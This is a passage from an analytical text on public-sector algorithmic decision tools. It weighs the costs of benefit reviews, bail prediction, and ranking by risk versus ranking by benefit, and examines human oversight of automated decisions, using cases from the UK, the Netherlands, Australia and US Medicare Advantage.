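In November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing a machine-learning model to help choose Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether a claim is still correct. Universal Credit is the country's main working-age benefit. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports the department as saying that staff will always make the decision on any selected claim, and that the reviews have already saved taxpayers £1.7 billion. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, replies that only 21% of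 reviews find a payment error, so many people go through an intrusive check for nothing. It adds that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK.

Both figures describe the review programme, which had been running for years before the test, so neither is evidence about the new model. The 21% is close to the official rate. The National Audit Office found in *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, which was less than the department had expected. But the programme saved £581 million over three years, 11% more than expected. A programme can therefore beat its savings target while reviewing more correct claims per error than planned.

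The savings can be roughly compared with the harm. Staff had reviewed 1.15 million claims by March 2025, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, which works out at about £505 saved per review. If a fifth of those reviews found errors, some 920,000 were of correct claims. An average harm of about £630 to each person whose claim was correct would then have cancelled the whole saving, even if the reviews had cost nothing. The true break-even figure is lower, because the reviews occupied around 6,000 staff by then.

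Nobody seems to have put a value on that harm. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review. Such interviews can show what a review involves for the claimant, but they can't provide an average for $H$.

Sir Peter Schofield, then the department's most senior official, told a committee of MPs that the reviews had at first delivered a return of seven to one. He later corrected this in writing to say that they had only been "expected to deliver" that return. Fraud and error in Universal Credit fell from 14.7% of spending in 2021–22 to 8.5% in 2025–26. But the *Welfare trends report* (2026) from the OBR, Britain's official budget forecaster, found limited evidence on the causes, so the fall doesn't show that the reviews worked.

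In October 2026, an MP asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of the referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristics such as age and disability. DWP gave none of these numbers in its reply, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), but said it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This is compatible with the test, because DWP maintains that Universal Credit reviews are not fraud investigations. However, someone who read only the reply would probably not guess that a model was helping to choose people for review. The distinction may also matter less to claimants, since a review can end in recovery of the money and, where DWP thinks it appropriate, a penalty or prosecution, according to *DWP's targeted case review* by CPAG, a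 charity that campaigns against child poverty.

The same reply includes a target of £14.6 billion in savings by the end of 2030–31. The target covers all of the department's work on fraud, error and debt, and none of it is a measured result of the model.

The best argument for the model is that it could spare people with correct claims from review. At a hit rate of 20%, staff must review 500 claims to find 100 errors, and the other 400 claims are correct. If the model raised the hit rate to 40%, staff would need only 250 reviews, and 150 people would be reviewed without cause. The number would fall this far only if the department carried out fewer reviews. If it still carried out 500, it would find 200 errors, but 300 people would be reviewed without cause.

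The department has some reason to think that a model can do better than its current approach. Since 2021 it has used another model to check requests for advances, which are early payments to new claimants. According to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, that model is about three times as effective as a control group at identifying high-risk advances. Deciding whether to grant an advance is a different task and involves different kinds of fraud, so the new model may not do as well.

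Targeted reviews should be compared with a control group of randomly chosen claims, and they have not always done better. Tech Monitor's *DWP's fraud and error checking AI still displaying signs of bias* reports that in 2023 an MP, Jonathan Djanogly, pointed out that targeted reviews were finding errors in about 30% of cases, the same as random sampling. He asked why the department needed to spend the money. Neil Couling, the official in charge, answered that AI could achieve a higher hit rate. To show that it has, the department would have to review some randomly chosen claims over the same months and by the same methods as the claims the model selects.

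An agency can have a good average hit rate and still open reviews it shouldn't. Suppose half of the selected claims have a 35% chance of error and half have a 7% chance. The average is 21%, well above the 10% threshold for an agency that ignores harm, but by that same threshold the agency should not review any claim in the second half. To set the threshold well, an agency needs to know the hit rate among the least suspicious claims it selects. If those claims come mostly from one group, such as disabled people, that group also faces most of the needless reviews.

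### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The value of $H$ depends heavily on what officials do to people after the tool selects them. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials' treatment of those people did far more harm than taking up an afternoon of their time.

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards childcare costs, and parents had to pay the rest. It used a risk classification model to select applications for staff to check. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model used whether an applicant was a Dutch national as a risk indicator, and ruled that this was unlawful and discriminatory. In 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data. The model therefore made the selection of parents for checks unfair, but it did not determine how much those parents had to repay.

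The tax authority decided how much parents had to repay, using a strict reading of the law. A parliamentary committee of inquiry called the approach "all or nothing" in its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). Parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs lost the whole benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that childcare costs €12,000 a year and the state pays €10,000 of it. A mother can prove that she paid €1,500 of her €2,000 share, but has lost the receipt for the other €500. That €500 is one twenty-fourth of the total cost, so a proportionate rule would cut her benefit by one twenty-fourth, or about €417. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she would have to repay all €10,000.

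The committee blamed several institutions. Parliament had passed a harsh law that made little allowance for hardship, and officials had treated whole groups of parents as suspects. The country's highest administrative court had upheld the strict reading for years and did not accept until October 2019 that officials could reduce the benefit in proportion. The tax authority also refused ordinary payment plans to parents it had labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

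The tax authority had identified some of the families without the model. In 2017 the National Ombudsman reported that officials had stopped the benefits of 232 families because they suspected the childminding agency the families used, without first establishing that each family had done something wrong. The total number of families harmed in the scandal is therefore a poor measure of the model's effect.

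The two faults would have needed separate repairs. Removing the nationality indicator would have changed which parents the model selected, but those parents would still have gone through the same all-or-nothing process. If the rule had been proportionate, the model would still have discriminated, but most of the people it selected would have owed little or nothing.

The all-or-nothing rule would also distort any threshold an agency based on it. If checking an application costs €100 and officials count the €10,000 they reclaim from the mother as the gain, then under the formula they should check any application with more than a 1% chance of such an error, even before they consider harm. If they count only the €417, the threshold is 24%. Using the larger figure treats money taken under a cruel rule as a return on investigation, as with the false debts in Robodebt.

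### What the bail study left out

In the childcare case, a payoff was given the wrong weight. Sometimes a study leaves out a payoff entirely, and then decisions that look like mistakes may not be mistakes. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known attempt to address this problem, which it calls *omitted-payoff bias*.

Kleinberg and colleagues studied pretrial release using records of about 555,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released just under 74% of them. The researchers trained a model to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court if released, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk. The model used the defendant's charge, past record and age, but not race.

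As with refused loans, nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers partly got round this by comparing judges. Courts assigned cases more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 and a strict one releases 80. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour is on record, and count as jailed the ten with the highest risk predicted by the model. They then compare how many of the remaining 80 missed court with how many of the strict judge's 80 did. This compares the model with the strict judge at the same release rate, without guessing how a jailed person would have behaved. In the study, the model chose better than the stricter judges did.

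This method can test only which released people to jail, not which jailed people to release. For the main estimates, the researchers therefore had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same recorded characteristics. They also checked how the results changed if the jailed defendants were riskier. They estimated that following the model could cut missed court appearances by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without more missed appearances.

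Much of this gain came from the extremes of predicted risk. Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

A judge who also weighs the harm of detention could defend some of these decisions. Detaining someone is worthwhile when $pL > D$, where $p$ is the risk that the defendant misses the court appearance, $L$ is the harm to society if that happens, and $D$ is the harm that detention does to the defendant. Suppose $L$ is 10 units. One defendant has a 40% risk and would lose a job and a flat if jailed, so $D$ is 6. Another has a 30% risk and would lose much less, so $D$ is 2. The judge should release the first (4 is less than 6) and detain the second (3 is more than 2). Judged only on missed appearances, which are all the model includes, these decisions look like a mistake because the judge detained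 the lower-risk defendant.

Kleinberg and colleagues tested several versions of the objection. Following the model's ranking would also have reduced violent crime, which judges might have been trying to prevent instead. Judges might also have been trying to avoid jailing too many Black and Hispanic defendants, so the researchers required the model to jail no larger a share of these groups than the judges had. The model kept almost all of its gains.

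The study had no measure of how much detention would harm each defendant, so it assumed the harm was the same for everyone. This assumption weakens the estimates but probably doesn't overturn them. The judges' choices would be fully justified only if detention harmed the riskiest defendants unusually badly, and there is no obvious reason why it would. It seems more likely that judges made many errors and some humane exceptions, though the proportions can't be determined from the records.

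The gains are also simulated. The estimates assume that judges follow the model's recommendations, and they leave out the effects of other changes that tend to accompany a tool. New Jersey, for example, introduced a risk assessment as part of a wider move away from cash bail. Liu and colleagues warn that it is hard to separate the effect of such tools on jail populations from the effect of the reforms around them.

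### Risk and benefit

A judge can be fairly sure that detaining a defendant will stop them from missing court by absconding, so detention has a larger effect on defendants who are more likely to abscond. Tutoring, home visits and job training are less dependable, and the people most likely to do badly may be the ones a particular kind of help doesn't work for.

Let $r_0$ be a person's risk of a bad outcome without help and $r_1$ the risk with it. People can be ranked by risk, with the highest $r_0$ first, or by expected benefit, with the largest $r_0 - r_1$ first. Suppose a school district has 100 tutoring places and 100 students of each of three types.

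| Type of student | Risk of dropping out without tutoring | Risk with tutoring | Dropouts prevented by 100 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely attends | 80% | 75% | 5 |
| Attends but is failing maths | 50% | 30% | 20 |
| Passing, with low marks | 20% | 12% | 8 |

Even with a perfectly accurate risk score, a district that ranks students by risk gives the places to those who rarely attend and prevents five dropouts. If it ranks them by benefit instead, it gives the places to those who are failing maths and prevents 20.

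Ranking people by risk and ranking them by benefit give the same order when help removes the same proportion of everyone's risk, because the benefit is then a fixed fraction of $r_0$, the risk without help. If tutoring halved every student's risk, the highest-risk students would gain most. Many programmes rank by risk as if help worked this way, but they seldom state or test the assumption. If help instead lowered everyone's risk by the same number of percentage points, the total benefit would be the same whoever received it.

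Benefit is a better guide to the total than risk, but much harder to estimate. A district can estimate a type's risk from untutored students alone, but to estimate the benefit it must compare them with similar students who got tutoring, preferably by assigning places at random. With 100 students in each arm, the 20-point benefit for those failing maths would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. A difference like the one between 5 and 8 points would be too small to detect. If a developer divides students into dozens of types, each will contain very few students, and some types may appear to benefit most only by chance.

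Ranking by benefit also raises a moral objection, because it can pass over the worst-off people year after year if they are hard to help. Someone with Rawlsian sympathies might prefer preventing five dropouts among students who rarely attend to preventing 20 among the others. But a low benefit may mean only that the district has the wrong programme for them. Students who rarely attend might gain more from a bus, or from someone to look after a younger brother, than from maths tutoring they miss. The district can use a risk score to identify these students and an estimate of benefit to see that they need something else.

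Few public tools seem to estimate benefit directly, but Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot of one that did. It recommended to caseworkers the job programme with the best estimated effect for each jobseeker.

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's schools are a large-scale test of ranking by risk. The state's Dropout Early Warning System gives schools a score for each student years before the student is due to finish high school, and labels some students as higher risk. Schools then decide whether and how to respond.

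Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated the system with nearly a decade of data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. They found that it predicted well, as students with worse scores were less likely to graduate. To find out whether the warnings helped, they compared students whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off for a risk label. These students were nearly identical, so a jump in graduation at the cut-off would suggest that the label had made a difference. The label may have raised graduation by a few per cent, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect.

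This is limited evidence of failure, because the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a modest success. Even a few per cent more graduates would justify such an inexpensive tool. The comparison also concerns students near the cut-offs, so it could miss large benefits to those far above them. Still, the lack of a clearer result is somewhat disappointing after so many years of accurate predictions.

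The most likely explanation is that a warning doesn't increase a school's capacity to help. A head teacher with one counsellor for several hundred students still has only one after getting a list of names, many of which the teachers could have guessed. By contrast, Liu and colleagues report that a data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. Students got advice as well as a score, so the trial can't show how much the data contributed, but it suggests that the right kind of help can work.

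Perdomo and colleagues also ask whether Wisconsin needs individual scores. Students at high risk are concentrated in certain schools and districts, so the researchers argue that the state could direct help just as efficiently by choosing schools, using only information about the students' surroundings. They argue that this would hold even if individual predictions were accurate and the help effective.

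The argument for helping whole schools rather than individual students depends on how risk is distributed. If risk differs mostly between schools, a state can send three more counsellors to a struggling school and reach most of the right students without labelling anyone. But in a large mixed school where a handful of students are in serious trouble, spreading the same help across everybody would waste most of it. Money for a whole school can also pay for smaller classes or a better bus service, which nobody would think to buy from looking at a list of individual students.

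### When there is too little to go round

The threshold formula assumes that an agency can act on every case above the threshold, but often it can't. If 400 claims pass the threshold and staff have time to review only 100, they should review the 100 with the highest expected value. A budget cut therefore raises the effective threshold, even if nobody has changed their mind about the harms and benefits.

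*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) examines how scarcity affects different groups under two simple rules. Under *hierarchical prioritisation*, an agency ranks categories of people and serves everyone in one category before starting on the next. If the supply runs out partway through a category, everyone in that category has an equal chance of being served. Under *weighted prioritisation*, each category gets a fixed share of the supply, so nobody's chance is zero.

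An invented example shows the difference. A city has 1,000 homeless people, 200 classed as urgent and 800 as ordinary. Groups A and B each have 500 members, with 150 of the urgent people in group A and 50 in group B.

| Homes available | Rule | Group A housed | Group B housed | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | Urgent first | 65% | 55% | 10 points | 1.2 |
| 100 | Urgent first | 15% | 5% | 10 points | 3.0 |
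| 100 | Half to each category | 11.9% | 8.1% | 3.8 points | 1.5 |

When the supply drops from 600 homes to 100, the gap between the two groups' chances of getting a home stays at 10 percentage points. But group A's chance goes from slightly higher than group B's to three times as high. Moon and Guha suggest that an official who looks at the gap may think little has changed, while people waiting for a home are more likely to notice the ratio. Giving half of the homes to each category cuts the ratio to 1.5.

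Under the hierarchical rule, when one group's chance is close to zero, a small change in the supply can greatly change the ratio between the two groups' chances. If one group has a 40% chance and the other 1%, the ratio is 40. If both chances rise by one percentage point, the ratio falls to 20.5.

Moon and Guha's example with real data shows a smaller gap. They took the numbers of families and single adults in the shelters of a large North American city in October 2024, divided into refugee claimants and others, and assumed that families would be housed first. With homes for 5% of the people in shelters, 5.5% of refugee claimants and 4.4% of others would get one. A claimant's chance would be 26% higher, even though the rule doesn't use refugee status. If 70% of the homes went to families and 30% to single adults, it would be 13% higher. Moon and Guha chose these weights arbitrarily, and they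 didn't ask anyone in the shelters how the system felt to them, so the claim about what people notice remains a plausible guess.

The model also leaves out how much each person would benefit from a home. In the invented city, splitting the homes takes 50 away from urgent cases. If "urgent" means a family sleeping in a car with a baby, a more even ratio between groups A and B may be a poor reason to make that family wait. If it means a few more points on an unreliable questionnaire, the case for splitting the homes is much stronger. Moon and Guha don't reject prioritisation, and they accept that a pure lottery may be ethically unacceptable when some people's needs are far more acute than others'.

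The table gives a reason to doubt that better ranking lets governments manage with less. However 100 homes are shared out, they house no more than 100 people, whereas 500 more homes would help both groups far more than any change of rule. Liu and colleagues similarly observe that an agency may serve its goals better by increasing what it has to give than by adjusting who gets it. An agency deciding whether to buy a ranking tool could compare the tool's benefits with those of spending the same money on more places.

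A lottery can still be useful near the cut-off, where differences in score are too small to be reliable. If 20 homes are left and the 60 candidates nearest the cut-off have scores that differ by less than the tool's margin of error, the city could draw 20 names from the 60 with very little loss of accuracy. A year later, it could compare the 20 people who got a home with the 40 who did not, and begin to learn how much the homes help people like them, which a risk score doesn't measure.

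## How staff use the tool's advice

When a person makes the final decision, a threshold determines only what the tool recommends. Ruth, the shift worker in the earlier example, misses appointments because of her job. A doctor who knows this can give her a place despite her low score, which serves a goal that the target variable left out. But a doctor could also accept every score without opening a file, or make exceptions only for patients who ask.

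### Accepting wrong advice

People *over-rely* on a tool when they accept its advice even though their own judgement would have been better. Even specialists do this. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans for signs of cancer. Each scan came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system, but the researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong on purpose. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced group rated 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%. Correct suggestions may have helped the radiologists, which would explain some of this gap, but it is still very large for specialists doing their own job.

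Explaining the advice can make staff less likely to catch its mistakes. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Bansal and co-authors in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. An explanation of Ruth's score would truthfully list her low bills and few appointments, which a busy doctor might take as signs of good health.

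Wrong targets are probably harder to catch than wrong ratings. Each of the 12 misleading suggestions conflicted with something visible on the scan. But a tool that ranks patients by cost can predict Ruth's spending perfectly, so nothing in her file may look like a mistake. The fault appears only when someone compares many patients. Experiments offer little guidance on this, because Guerdan and colleagues found that only a small fraction of earlier studies of how people decide with AI advice looked at anything related to a wrong target variable.

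### Overriding for some people and not others

Staff who question a tool's advice may not question it equally for everyone. Suppose a tool gives too little help to 20 people in each of two towns. In the first town, families know how to complain, and staff correct 15 of the 20 errors. In the second town, staff correct only five. Every override is right, and total errors fall from 40 to 20. But 15 of the remaining 20 errors are in the second town, whereas the tool alone made the same number in each. An agency that checks only whether each override was justified will miss this disparity.

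Habit can affect how staff use a tool's advice. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) argues that fraud examiners tend to favour familiar patterns of fraud and rely too heavily on risk scores. An examiner who favoured familiar patterns would pursue a flagged case that resembled last year's cases and dismiss one that didn't, so the agency would keep finding the kind of fraud it already knew about.

### Giving extra weight to the number on the screen

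A tool can also change how people weigh their goals. In the bail example, a judge should detain a defendant whose risk of missing court, $p$, is above $D/L$, where $D$ is the harm of detention and $L$ is the harm of a missed appearance. If $D$ is 6 and $L$ is 10, the threshold is 60%. A risk tool shows the judge a number for $p$, but the judge still has to imagine $D$. If the judge starts to act as if $D$ were only 4, the threshold falls to 40%, and the judge jails a defendant with a 50% risk even though the prediction is accurate.

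Ben Green and Yiling Chen found evidence that risk assessments can change how people weigh risk in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021). They had 2,140 members of the public make simulated decisions about pretrial release or government home-improvement loans, with or without a risk assessment. In the pretrial task, the assessment made participants more sensitive to increases in perceived risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, it made them more cautious, which cut the aid they granted by 8.3%. Green and Chen concluded that these changes counteracted the potential benefits of more accurate predictions.

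The participants were not judges or loan officers, and the effect on bail was small, so the experiment can't show how large the problem is in a real court. It still gives agencies a reason to test more than whether a tool improves their staff's predictions. More cautious officials will give people less help with home repairs, which was the purpose of the loan programme.

### What a reviewer needs

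A reviewer has to know what the score predicts before they can correct a wrong objective. A nurse who thinks a score of 90 means "very ill", when it means "likely to be expensive", has no reason to look for patients like Ruth, who are ill but unlikely to cost much. A tool's name can hide what it predicts, since "risk score" could mean either.

The reviewer also needs information that the tool lacks. Guerdan and colleagues give as examples a doctor with a new test result and a social worker who has heard a caller describe a family's situation. Without such information, a reviewer can only reassess the same facts, usually less consistently than the software.

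A natural experiment in Allegheny County suggests how valuable such information can be. A technical fault caused the county's child-welfare tool to show hotline workers the wrong score for some reports. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a 2020 paper by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, reports that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could draw on the call itself and the family's records. However, these calculation errors were easier to notice than a tool predicting the wrong outcome for everyone would be.

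Staff also need enough time to check the tool's recommendations. A worker with 40 to check in a 7.5-hour day has about 11 minutes for each. If reading a file properly takes half an hour, the worker can read 15 files and must approve the other 25 with little or no checking.

Letting staff override the tool is useless if they suffer for doing so. A worker who overrides it and is wrong has to answer for the mistake alone, whereas one who follows bad advice can blame the tool, so a nervous employee has good reason to agree with it. Managers make this worse if they treat a high override rate as a sign of poor work, since the tool itself may be at fault.

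### When caseworkers and managers have different aims

A reviewer with all of these advantages might still use them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. Tschiatschek and colleagues distinguish a *strategic decision-maker*, such as a politician or regulator who chooses a tool to serve long-term aims, from a *practical decision-maker*, such as a caseworker who decides what happens to each person. In their main example, a government wants to reduce unemployment and perhaps narrow gaps between groups. A tool predicts each jobseeker's prospects and recommends who should get training, and a caseworker accepts or changes the recommendation.

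If caseworkers can change anything, the government has no control over the result. Even if they may change only a small share of cases, the government can pick the wrong tool by assuming that they will change none. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest a cautious way to choose:

$$A^* = \arg\max_{A}\ \min_{\pi \in \Pi(A)} F(\pi).$$

Here $\Pi(A)$ is the set of ways caseworkers could decide cases with tool $A$, and $F(\pi)$ is how well one of those ways, $\pi$, serves the government's aims. The government chooses the tool whose worst possible result is best. Suppose one tool scores 10 if caseworkers follow it and 4 if they use their discretion as badly as they can, while another scores 8 and 7. The government would choose the second because its worst score is higher. This rule is rather pessimistic because it treats caseworkers as if they were trying to defeat the policy.

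Researchers tested how much small changes matter in a simulation using house prices in 506 areas of Boston. A model sorted areas by whether their typical house price was above the median. The strategist also wanted the sorting not to depend on an area's share of Black residents or its property tax rate, and gave these two aims weights of 0.5 and 0.25. Many quite different pairs of weights produced the same decisions in at least 99% of areas. A caseworker who can change about five of the 506 decisions can therefore replace the results of one set of values with those of another.

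In a second test, the simulated caseworker had no agenda and changed some of the model's decisions to match the recorded outcomes. The more decisions the caseworker changed, the worse both fairness measures became, because the recorded outcomes contained the bias that the strategist wanted to counteract. A conscientious official who thinks the job is to predict accurately could undo a policy in the same way without realising that the policy exists.

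A third test divided the areas between caseworkers. Even when each caseworker pursued the strategist's aims within their own part of the population, the combined result differed from what the strategist would have chosen for everyone. The differences were not much larger than the margins of error, but an invented example with two job centres shows why this can happen.

| Office | Men given training | Women given training |
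|---|---|---|
| North, with places for half its clients | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 |
| South, with places for a tenth | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| **Both offices** | **42%** | **18%** |

Each office treats men and women equally, yet men are more than twice as likely to get training overall. No caseworker can see this gap from their own files. Tschiatschek and colleagues recommend telling caseworkers which values the policy should serve and showing them running statistics on decisions across all offices.

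No real caseworkers took part in the simulation, and in the third test the models were right only 45% to 55% of the time, about as often as a coin flip would be. The simulation therefore shows how much effect a few overrides can have, but gives no evidence of how officials use them. A caseworker could also use overrides to correct a policy whose designers had chosen a bad target.

### Australia's aged-care assessments

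Australia's Support at Home programme pays for services that help older people stay out of residential care, but the staff who assess them no longer have the power to decide their funding or priority. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the level of funding and another sets the person's priority. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the tool became mandatory in November 2025. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administration actions* (2025) confirms that the funding classification is an automated decision.

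Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* puts annual funding at roughly A$10,700 for the lowest of eight levels and A$78,100 for the highest, so an error of one level can cost a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. According to the article, the levels came from experts' estimates of how much support people would need, given their answers. There is no public evidence that anyone has checked these estimates against the services that led to good outcomes. The tool therefore applies some experts' general estimates, and the assessor who has met the person cannot correct them.

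The source of the ban on overriding the tool was unclear. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, said he had traced it to page 37 of a user guide, and that the rule cited there did not mention overrides. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, later concluded that the law gives assessors no authority to replace the tool's decision. Both may be right if the rules neither forbid nor permit overrides.

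Complaints soon followed. iTnews reports that many people who asked for a new assessment because their health had got worse ended up with a lower level of support. A Senate inquiry heard that the department had received 834 requests for internal review since November. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, so if it kept up that pace, fewer than 1% of people assessed asked for a review. This is a poor guide to how often the tool is wrong, because some of the 834 may have had a correct result, and many people who didn't ask may have been too ill to do so or unable to tell from the result what had gone wrong. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* adds that the industry body Ageing Australia had collected more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, but that count doesn't show the error rate either.

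The department also held assessors responsible for results they could not change. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* describes the department as blaming them when the tool produced an inappropriate result. The department then introduced a way to edit assessments afterwards. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that an expert criticised this as inefficient. If staff can edit answers but still can't change the result, an assessor who wants to help a client will be tempted to exaggerate the answers until the funding goes up. Anyone who later tries to improve the algorithm would then be working from false records.

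On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to let assessors override the tool. The Greens, the opposition Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock sponsored it, and the governing Labor party voted against it (Egan, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, 2026). The bill requires such tools to support assessors' professional judgement, not replace it. The government offered a narrower remedy. The aged care minister described an "escalation option" that would let the head of the department decide a small number of cases that the tool doesn't capture well (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National*, 2026).

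The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his report on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not followed two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations on automated decisions. The department pointed to 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, but Anderson replied that these involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. He recommended a law letting officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes him saying that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent".

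Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, so his report is strong evidence that people lacked a proper remedy but much weaker evidence that assessors would have made better decisions. The department standardised to share limited funds consistently, and the example of the two towns shows that this is a serious argument. Anderson also found that the department had not verified that all assessors held the clinical qualifications it required (UA.News, *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, relaying The Guardian), which complicates the case for overrides.

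Even so, a complete ban on overrides is hard to defend. The department could allow overrides, require a written reason for each and compare them between regions. This would keep much of the consistency. The department expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithms should report in the first half of that year. The bill had not passed the lower house by July. According to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a Senate committee has also called for an immediate change in the law to allow overrides.

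### American insurers and care after hospital

Insurers in the United States have defended their tools by saying that staff make the final decision. Private companies run Medicare Advantage plans as an alternative to the government's Medicare insurance. These plans often require *prior authorisation*, meaning that the insurer must approve care before the patient gets it. Care that needs approval includes stays in facilities where older people recover after leaving hospital.

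The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations spent more than a year examining how the three largest of these insurers handled such requests, and obtained over 280,000 pages of emails, strategy documents and data. Its majority staff reported in October 2024. A year later the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, summarised the findings in a letter to UnitedHealthcare, one of the three. According to the letter, insurers refused a growing share of requests for admission to certain facilities while they were investing heavily in predictive technology (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2025). The report also documented ways staff may have come under pressure to follow the software's recommendations.

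All the companies consistently denied that they used AI to make final decisions about patients' care. The subcommittee's evidence doesn't prove them wrong. Refusals can rise for many reasons while a company is buying software, the data ended in 2022, and the investigators wrote only "may have" despite having so many documents. But the denial covers only who made the final decision. A nurse who signs every refusal has made that decision, but if she expects trouble from her manager whenever she disagrees with the tool, she may in practice have little more freedom than an Australian assessor.

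Better data could show how much freedom such staff have. If they agreed with 99% of the tool's recommendations to refuse care and spent two minutes on each, their approval would be a formality. The insurers' answer would be quite convincing if staff changed a fifth of those recommendations after reading the patient's notes. The federal agency that runs Medicare proposed in December 2024 that insurers report more data and follow stricter rules on AI, but it left these provisions out of its final rule in April 2025. The agency says an algorithm may assist with a decision as long as the decision is based on the individual patient's circumstances, but outsiders can hardly check this without such data.

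### When review does more good than harm

Human review helps only if reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce. Let $e$ be the share of the tool's recommendations that are wrong, $c$ the share of those that reviewers put right, and $s$ the share of correct recommendations that they spoil. Review reduces the number of errors when

$$e\,c > (1-e)\,s.$$

Suppose reviewers correct 40% of a tool's wrong recommendations and wrongly change 5% of its right ones. If the tool is wrong 30% of the time, they correct 120 cases in every 1,000 and introduce errors in 35. If it is wrong 10% of the time, they correct 40 and introduce errors in 45, so the agency would make slightly fewer errors without reviewers. If a wrongful refusal does far more harm than a wrongful approval, the agency should give wrongful refusals more weight, and might let staff overturn only refusals.

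The evidence on $c$ is mixed. The radiologists missed most of the planted errors, and the analysts in the Anthropic trial mostly adopted whichever measure the AI agent favoured. The doctors in the health-cost study chose patients who were about as ill as patients picked at random from those with the same scores. The Allegheny workers, who had independent information about each family and the power to act on it, did better. Human review therefore seems a reasonable safeguard against isolated mistakes when staff have both, but it is a poor one against a wrong target variable, which shifts thousands of scores in the same direction without making any of them look strange. The DWP has promised that staff will decide every Universal Credit case its model selects, but the value of that promise, like that of a legal duty of human oversight, depends on the conditions in which those staff work.

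Reviewers can still help expose a wrong target if somebody collects their objections. Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) claims that the aged-care algorithm leaves people with motor neurone disease, which can progress quickly, without even basic support. An assessor who meets one such patient may attribute the result to bad luck. If 50 assessors recorded the same objection, the department would have good reason to suspect that the algorithm gives too little weight to how fast an illness progresses. Anderson found that the department had made too little use of complaints to detect faults, according to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026), a French account of his report. Recording assessors' disagreements would not require a change in the law, and the department could use the records to correct the algorithm for patients whose own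 assessors never objected.

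## When the deployer wants something different from the public

Assessors' objections can improve an algorithm only if the department that collects them wants a better one. Some deployers are content with a tool that serves them and harms other people, as Mark was with his social network. Economists call this a *principal-agent problem*, in which a principal gives a task to an agent who has different aims and knows more about the work. Here the deployer is the agent and the public, usually represented by a regulator, is the principal.

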